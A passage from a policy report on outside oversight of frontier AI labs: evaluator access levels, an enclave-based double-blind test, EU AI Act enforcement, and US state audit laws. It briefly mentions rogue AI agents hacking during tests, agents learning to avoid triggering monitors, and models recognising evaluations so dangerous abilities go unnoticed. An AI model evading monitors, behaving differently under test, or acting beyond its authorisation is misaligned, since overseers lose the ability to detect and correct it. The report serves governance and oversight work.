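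Anthropic and Google were among those consulted. But when the site opened in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Companies have been more willing to pay for the reports they want than to protect people who send them others. That is understandable, but a company that sets the scope of its own reward scheme has considerable control over which flaws outsiders spend time on.

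### A legal right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, gives researchers access that a company can't simply refuse. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users a month in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Researchers can ask these companies directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For internal data they apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. A request goes like this:

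1. The researcher applies through an online portal, naming the data she wants and how it would help her study a "systemic risk", such as harm to children or to elections. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision, and for many of the largest platforms that is Ireland.
2. The coordinator vets her. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and be able to keep the data safe. She must also promise to publish her results free of charge.
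3. The coordinator has 80 working days to refuse or to send the platform a formal request.
4. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides.
5. The platform provides the data, if necessary on a secure system that the researcher can use but not copy from.

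This reverses several features of embedded evaluation. A public body chooses the researcher, she chooses the question, and she has a duty to publish. The company can object that the data contains trade secrets, but it doesn't decide whether the objection succeeds. But she sees only the data she thought to ask for, and has to file another application to follow up a lead that an embedded evaluator could check the same afternoon.

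The law has been slow to take effect. The EU passed it in 2022, but researchers could not request internal data until 29 October 2025, after the Commission had written the detailed rules. Enforcement so far has concerned public data. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. In October 2025 it also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures for researchers too burdensome. A legal right is better than a company's goodwill, but waiting for enforcement could take up most of a three-year research grant.

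Article 40 also covers services rather than AI models as such. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, well above the threshold for designation. But legislators wrote the article with news feeds and recommendations in mind, and a request about a search service probably would not give researchers access to a model's training data, let alone to a model that the company uses only internally.

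### Three levels of access

Outside researchers and evaluators often say they need "deeper access", which can mean many things. Charnock and colleagues made the phrase more precise by separating access to the model, information about it and the time available, then combining these into three levels. They designed the levels for evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities, usually before release.

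| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Send inputs and read outputs, including from checkpoints, from a version without safety training and with filters off; read the model's written reasoning | Outline of the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, how its safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
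| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also fine-tune the model, control how it picks its words, and see the probabilities it gives them and how the filters respond | Also detailed methods of the company's own tests and settings for tools | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 ("white-box") | Also examine and alter the model's internal workings and retrain it towards goals of their choice | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | When the decision to release depends on the result |

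Even the lowest level of access is much better than what the public gets. A university group that pays for an ordinary account cannot get checkpoints or switch off the filters, and has no guarantee that the model will still be available in 20 days.

Access to probabilities shows why the second level is useful. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 tries. A tester who can only read outputs and samples 1,000 of them has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. But a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a tester who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely that exact answer is without waiting for it to appear. She would still have to think of the answer first, and her calculation would not cover the many other ways the model could word it.

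More access can also expose the company's secrets. Other researchers have shown that someone with these probabilities can work out details of a model's architecture, which Anthropic doesn't share even with METR. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting what each person can do, and that AL2 is "clearly within reach". They are probably right about evaluators under contract. Offering the same access to hundreds of universities would be harder, because each account is another that somebody could steal or misuse.

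Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to try to interpret the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access. They match the levels to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Twenty business days is appropriate for most evaluations according to the code, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a week or less.

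Some of the paper's account is already out of date. In January 2026 no frontier developer appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI's pilots have since given Apollo more time and Goodfire access to model internals. METR's position at Anthropic doesn't fit the scale neatly, because its most valuable access is to staff and internal records. The levels cover what someone needs to test a model, but checking a company's conduct requires other things as well.

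### The double-blind test of Gemini

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions to a company's model, the company receives them and may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate those models' scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. Evaluators could avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers, but no company wants to hand over its weights.

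In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners announced a test that kept both the model's weights and the evaluators' questions secret. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025. AVERI tested it with questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime that no model had ever processed. The questions came from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test, using its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. Google could not see either evaluator's questions or the model's answers, and neither evaluator could see the weights, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software.

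The test ran inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The enclave can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. If anyone changes the software, the fingerprint changes. The full procedure, as Trask and colleagues set it out, works as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
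2. Each side asks for the fingerprint and checks that it matches the software it expects.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a dummy version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that fits.
4. Each side uploads the real thing, together with the code needed to run it.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them.

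#### How to approve code you can't read

The fifth step is difficult because the code contains secrets. Google's code shows how the model works, and an evaluator's code might reveal how she grades. But if Google hid its code completely, AVERI could not know whether the hidden code copied AVERI's questions and sent them to Google.

The solution is to let each side black out sensitive lines while the software checks what those lines can do. Any program is a series of small operations, and most of a model's are arithmetic, such as adding and multiplying large tables of numbers. The two sides agree on a list of operations that can't send anything out of the enclave, and the software confirms that the blacked-out lines use only those operations. AVERI wouldn't learn what Google's hidden code calculates, but it would know that the code couldn't pass the questions on.

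#### What AVERI still had to trust

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini uses some Google operations that aren't in any public library, and rewriting the model without them would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that it kept to the list. Google told AVERI about the problem, and AVERI accepted the limitation.

Other parts of the arrangement also relied on Google. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them. Here the cloud provider was Google, whose model AVERI was testing. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact version that ran, because building it requires private keys. AVERI also had to trust the chip makers, Intel and Nvidia.

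A fingerprint of the software also doesn't prove that the weights are the ones customers use. A company that wanted to cheat could upload a better-behaved version of its model. An evaluator could make this harder by sending some ordinary, non-secret questions to both the uploaded model and the one customers use, and comparing the answers.

The test nonetheless protected AVERI's questions much better than Google's usual interface, through which Google would have received them in readable form. It was a good defence against accidental leaks, which are a serious problem, but would have been weaker against a company determined to get the questions. Running the enclave with a different cloud provider would improve the protection.

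#### What it would take to do this more widely

The pilot kept the test secret, but AVERI could only send questions and read answers, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. The public also learned little about Gemini. MINT Research reports that AVERI graded the answers alone and gave Google a confidential report, and that nobody published a safety score.

But enclaves could support deeper access. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, has worked with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on a system for grey-box tests in which the weights never leave the enclave. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and OpenMined have shown that outsiders can query a private set of training data without seeing it. A researcher could use a similar method to count how often a dangerous subject appears in the data without the company revealing any documents. Tinfoil has a commercial interest,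 and the EleutherAI work was a demonstration, so neither shows that a frontier developer would allow such access to its best model.

The technology has improved quickly. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of a public dataset. Two years later Google was willing to put a commercial model's weights into an enclave. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing power required at less than 5%. The largest models are too big for the single Nvidia chip used in the pilot and would need many enclaves working together.

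Legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Google and a national safety institute can afford the lawyers, but a university department studying how a model answers in Swahili probably can't. If companies kept an enclave permanently available on standard terms, with the code already approved, the department could run its test without negotiating. The company would still decide who could use the enclave, unless a regulator vetted researchers, as under Article 40.

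## What can governments inspect and enforce?

A government can force a company to hand over evidence or withdraw a model only if a law or a binding agreement gives it that power. The British and American institutes that test frontier models have no such power and depend on the companies' consent, much as METR does. The European Union has had this power only since 2 August 2026.

| Body | Can it demand evidence? | Can it stop or delay a release? |
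|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes, under the AI Act | Yes, within the EU |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes, in an investigation | Only through a settlement or legal proceedings |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Yes, about the charity that controls OpenAI | Not directly, but a committee of that charity can |

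### The EU's powers, step by step

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

Take again the developer that says a person investigates every alarm from its monitor. If the company relies on that monitor to meet its duties, and the Commission doubts the claim, the Commission can proceed as follows:

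1. It can start with a "structured dialogue", an informal discussion of the company's tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
2. Under Article 91, it can demand the company's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. That could include the alarm logs. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.
3. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.
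4. Under Article 93, it can tell the company to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding.
5. Under Article 101, it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Incomplete answers and refusing access to a model can both lead to a fine, as long as the company acted intentionally or negligently.

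Before the Commission fines the company, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. This process could take years. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before it opens a case, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

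*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed rules for evaluations, lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. The access may include "all levels of access granted to employees". That resembles what Altman promised evaluators, but a company that refuses the Commission risks a fine.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's testers do. This keeps the company from seeing the test questions, which AVERI also tried to do by using an enclave.

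It is less clear that the Commission could question the engineer on duty. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interviews or visits to a company's offices. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can do both when it investigates an AI system a company has built on its own model, so it might be able to question the engineer in such a case. Employees can also contact the Commission through a confidential reporting tool, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

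### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission first used its powers in the last week of August, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. It sent one set of requests to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, covering security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. It sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

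The Commission did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them and reported that the Commission was investigating both over the summer's hacking incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeated the report but could not verify it independently.

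If Euronews is right, the case shows that legal power lets a regulator demand more than companies volunteer. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and they later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office thought the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. When METR and Redwood wanted more data on the Hugging Face attack, they could ask for it but had no legal power to demand it.

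In its requests, the Commission also asked companies what access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The answers could be very useful, because most of what the public knows about these arrangements comes from the companies and evaluators. But the Commission sent the requests before METR's team arrived at Anthropic and before OpenAI signed its four agreements, so it may have to ask again about those arrangements.

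A request for information is an early step and doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The next step could be an evaluation, which the Commission's scientific panel can prompt by sending a formal alert about a systemic risk. Most of the panel's members are academics. It held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

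### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. This could be a problem for the Commission, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers reach in such cases. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have warned that the exemption leaves Europeans "unprotected".

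The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The Act's other rules give this view some support. Companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That duty would make little sense if the law did not apply to a model until it went on sale.

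A court may eventually have to decide. In the meantime, the Commission can ask how a company secures the models it sells in Europe, and will probably learn a good deal from the answer about how the company contains its other models. But if the critics are right, the EU would have the least power over unreleased models used inside companies, where embedded evaluators are most useful.

### The British and American testing institutes

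The UK set up its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. It tests whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, whether they might escape human control, and how easily people can get round the models' safeguards. Companies give it access under voluntary agreements, often before a release. It publishes some of its results, and companies summarise others in their system cards.

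Its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, shows what government testers can find. In April 2026 the institute reported testing whether the model could take over a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

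The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company. The institute also had no control over the release. Anthropic had already decided to offer the model only to selected organisations, and could have sold it to everyone regardless of what the institute found.

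The American equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which concentrates on national security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026. CAISI said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none.

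The public has seen few of those evaluations. CAISI's most detailed reports have been about Chinese models. In one from 2025, it judged DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. CAISI can't block a release, and the White House Accord didn't change that.

These institutes can still influence companies. In 2025 Anthropic reported that government testers had found a way around its safeguards serious enough to make it redesign part of the system. A company has good reason to fix such a weakness, because the fix makes its product safer and costs little. It has much less reason to cooperate if the testers think the company should delay a model that a rival is about to match.

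### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

American authorities have more power after something has gone wrong. In September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and sworn testimony, so it could obtain the alarm logs and question the engineer.

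The FTC is limited mainly by its usual need to show a broken promise or an injury to consumers. If a company tells the public that a person investigates every alarm, and nobody does, the FTC may have a case for deception. The case is harder if the company never made the claim. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can negotiate a settlement and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

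FTC settlements often require outside assessments, and Facebook's two settlements show how much the terms matter. After the first, in 2012, Facebook hired PwC to assess its privacy controls. In 2017 PwC told the FTC that the controls were working, although Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already obtained data on tens of millions of users. The second settlement, in 2019, let the FTC approve or remove the assessor and barred the assessor from relying mainly on statements by Facebook's management. A settlement with an AI company could require an embedded evaluator on similar terms, and the company could not then end the arrangement at will.

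### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general supervise charities, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI. In October 2025 this gave California and Delaware an opportunity to set safety conditions when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The two states allowed it in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, goes through what is publicly known about each of them. The most important for safety are these:

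- In decisions on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release.
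- The committee's chair may sit only on the nonprofit's board, and at least one more director had to do the same within a year.
- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission every year, and its leaders must meet the attorneys general regularly.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody at the company had resisted. Neither the British nor the American institute has comparable power.

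It is also the committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so people who can stop a release will see what the public can't.

It is unclear whether the committee can do this job well. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any staff. In September all the other members of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board, so nearly all the overseers were helping to run the business they oversee. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board as early as May, but nobody outside the company knows whether anyone told the committee.

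The attorneys general have an agreement they can enforce and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, which gives them a good foundation for an investigation. But the agreement binds only OpenAI, which accepted the conditions because it needed the states' permission. The states had no similar opportunity with Anthropic or Google.

### Too few people, and too little they can say

The EU has strong powers but few people to use them. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The New Indian Express later put the total at about 125. The Commission announced 38 more posts in July. The UK's institute has no legal powers but employs more than 100 technical staff.

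Officials also need to be good at testing models, which is getting harder. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The Commission could demand full access to a model, run its tests and see only good behaviour. To find out whether that behaviour was genuine, its staff might have to read the model's reasoning and examine how the company trained it, and few people outside the companies have experience of either.

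Government investigations are secretive too. Regnier said that the EU's rules had already made companies give information to regulators, but declined to give details. The Commission's experts must keep what they see confidential and, unlike METR at Anthropic, have no right to publish their own conclusions. The public could therefore learn less from an official with complete access than from an evaluator who has less access but can publish.

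The EU has a better rule on who decides what is secret than Anthropic's arrangement with METR, under which METR can only tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction. In formal EU proceedings, a company has to justify its confidentiality claims if the Commission asks, and the Commission can reject them. The Commission can even disclose a real business secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so. It has to notify the company and let it object, but the company can't veto the disclosure.

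### Politics and borders

Most frontier developers are American, so the EU can hardly enforce its AI Act without annoying the US government. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission's leaders before August, urging them to use the new powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

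American authorities can also prevent the EU from getting access to a model. The EU waited months to test Mythos after the United States imposed export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The UK's institute had published its results on the preview version in April. Most of the EU's wait may have come before its powers took effect, but those powers would not have solved the problem. If American law forbids a company to share a model that European law requires it to share, the Commission can fine the company or bar it from the EU market but may still not get the model.

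CAISI faces political pressure because it is part of the administration whose policies it serves. That doesn't make its tests wrong, but it publishes detailed criticism of Chinese models and little about American ones, which gives the public an uneven picture. A change of government could also quickly alter its priorities.

### Do governments need the evaluators?

Supporters of embedding can argue that legal powers are of little use to officials who don't know what to ask for. JPMorgan's examiners had far more authority than METR does and still missed the warnings. An evaluator who has spent months inside a company knows which logs exist, which training run went wrong and which engineer remembers it. A government would take years to build that knowledge, and would have to compete with the companies' salaries to hire the people it needed.

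Knowledge doesn't give evaluators any authority. METR can't make Anthropic reveal a model's architecture, and Transluce can't overrule OpenAI's refusals. If either company ignores a finding or ends the arrangement, the evaluator can only complain in public. The Commission can fine the company and take its model off the market.

Both arguments are right, and the obvious answer is for governments to hire the evaluators. EU rules allow this but make it awkward. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have recent agreements with developers. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, and it is a sensible precaution after what happened in Gujarat, but it counts against the people who know most about how AI developers work.

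The Commission could also use the evaluators' work without appointing them. Under Article 91, it can demand the private version of the report on the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI if it needs the evidence that OpenAI kept out of the public version to judge whether the company complied with the Act. If the Commission does this often, companies may show evaluators less because they expect regulators to read the private reports.

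## Which laws require outside audits, and would an embedded evaluation satisfy them?

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The audits don't begin until 2028. METR's current work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI would not satisfy that law, mainly because neither evaluator has agreed to judge whether the company follows its published safety rules. The EU asks for something closer to what METR and Apollo already do, but not from every company or for every model.

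### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Suppose a company publishes a rule that it will investigate every alarm, and argues in its risk report that it keeps the danger from rogue agents low. An outsider could test the model, review the argument or audit compliance with the rule.

| Type of check | What the outsider does | Evidence needed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the model | Tries to get agents past the monitor | The model, preferably without its safeguards, and time to test it | What the model could do under the conditions of the test |
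| Reviewing the risk argument | Asks whether the evidence shows that the danger is low | The report, the private data behind it and knowledge of the subject | Whether the company's reasoning supports its rating |
| Auditing compliance | Picks some alarms and finds out whether anyone investigated them | A clear rule, the logs and access to staff | Whether the company did what it had promised |

A company can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. Suppose its rule is that staff must investigate every alarm from the monitor on its AI agents. If the agents have learned not to set off the monitor, staff could follow the rule and still catch nothing. An auditor would correctly report that the company had complied, and someone would have to test the agents to show that the rule was useless. Similarly, METR found in May that Anthropic's evidence for a risk rating was weak, but it did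 not find that Anthropic had broken any rule.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which assures others that a statement is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard. They want audits of frontier developers to do both, checking the company's safety claims and judging its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. No law yet requires an audit that covers all of this.

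### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but doesn't explicitly require the evaluators to be outsiders. That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused and has to show compliance another way.

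Signatories must test their most capable models for systemic risks and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. They must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research notes. The duty arises when a company assesses a model, so the timing depends on the company's releases rather than a fixed schedule. After a release, the company should give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

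The Code has two exceptions to the requirement for outside testing:

- A company can skip it for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks have already been through a proper assessment.
- A company can go ahead without outsiders if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

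The first exception is reasonable for a minor update, although the company makes the comparison itself. The second could matter more than its drafters expected, because qualified evaluators are scarce and several companies now want the best ones. The Commission can question a company's use of either exception, but probably only after the model is on sale.

Evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the company's own report on the model, and the public may get no more than a summary. The evaluators assess models, and the Code does not require them to certify that the company has followed its safety rules.

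### Illinois SB 315

Illinois requires independent audits under SB 315, a frontier AI law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to third-party verification.

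The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law's formal name, sets these terms:

- It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.
- The company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets those thresholds, whichever is later.
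- The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay the auditor, but not by results.
- The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.
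- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with redactions, along with a summary. It must also send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The auditor's report must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

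#### What the auditor has to check

Lawyers disagree about the scope of the audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering the Act's obligations in general, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits it to the requirements for the company's safety framework. The Act refers to compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which supports the narrower reading because the duties to report incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. But a later provision, on federal laws that Illinois might accept instead of its own, treats an equivalent audit as one that includes incident reporting, so legislators may have intended a broader audit than the text requires.

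Section 10 requires the company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally, so an auditor would look at those too.

The same section forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. To check compliance, an auditor would have to compare what the company tells the public with what it knows. METR made such a comparison in its November review of Anthropic's August report.

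The main weakness is that each company writes its own framework. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must address, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and security for model weights, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. An auditor can catch a company breaking a promise to investigate every alarm, but would find it much harder to fail one that promised only to investigate alarms "as appropriate". The law could therefore encourage vaguer promises, although a company that materially changes its framework has to publish a justification.

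The fine for not having an audit is also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general seems to get only the redacted report, even on request. The Act protects any unredacted copies the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters expected the state to obtain some, but they did not explain how.

### California's two laws on auditors

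California adopted two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires developers to hire one. The first creates a voluntary scheme. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". A designated organisation may charge the companies it assesses market rates, as long as its fee doesn't depend on the result, but it must not rely on those companies for its operations or management.

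An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law dropped the commission. A company may still want an audit to help defend itself if someone sues over harm from its AI. An audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case, though not conclusive.

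The second law regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone offering or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor's report must give the evidence for its results and disclose any material gaps in the auditor's access. The company receives the report but has no duty under this law to publish it.

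AB 1405 has the strictest independence rules of these laws. An auditor can't assess its own work, or take on an audit if it has a financial, business or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Its staff can't negotiate for a job with a company they're auditing. People who left the company within the past 12 months can't audit work they had material responsibility for there. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

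These rules would probably be a problem for Faculty, whose parent runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Goodfire could not audit training runs it had helped OpenAI fix if its help amounted to designing or operating part of them. The Illinois law has no rule against auditing one's own work, but its ban on financial interests would keep Goodfire from auditing Anthropic while Anthropic owns part of Goodfire.

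### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. As introduced, the bill provides for two kinds of check, which would cover both whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

The bill would require a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers that have revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The first audit would take place at least a year after the bill became law.

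Only the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would need a separate assessment of whether their framework is adequate. Only a licensed verification organisation could carry out this assessment, which would also cover how well the company governs itself, monitors risks and deals with those it finds. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

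The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that this uses specialists' expertise and avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. It would fix the worst fault in the Illinois law, because a vague framework could be judged inadequate. But the bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Nobody knows how to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic as confidently as an auditor can count uninvestigated alarms, so two honest organisations could easily disagree.

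The bill is still in committee, and its sponsors are rewriting it. The July version would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, including new rules on third-party audits. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would not override stronger state laws, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

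The industry wants one national standard. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned about the cost of meeting different requirements in each state. A strong federal rule could give companies a single audit standard without weakening audit requirements, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law if the audits it requires are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

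Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Ted Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and he opposes federal rules that would prevent states from going further (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). If a federal audit requirement passes at all, it is therefore more likely to add to the Illinois law than to override it.

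### How much confidence should an audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit's conclusion, since two auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work.

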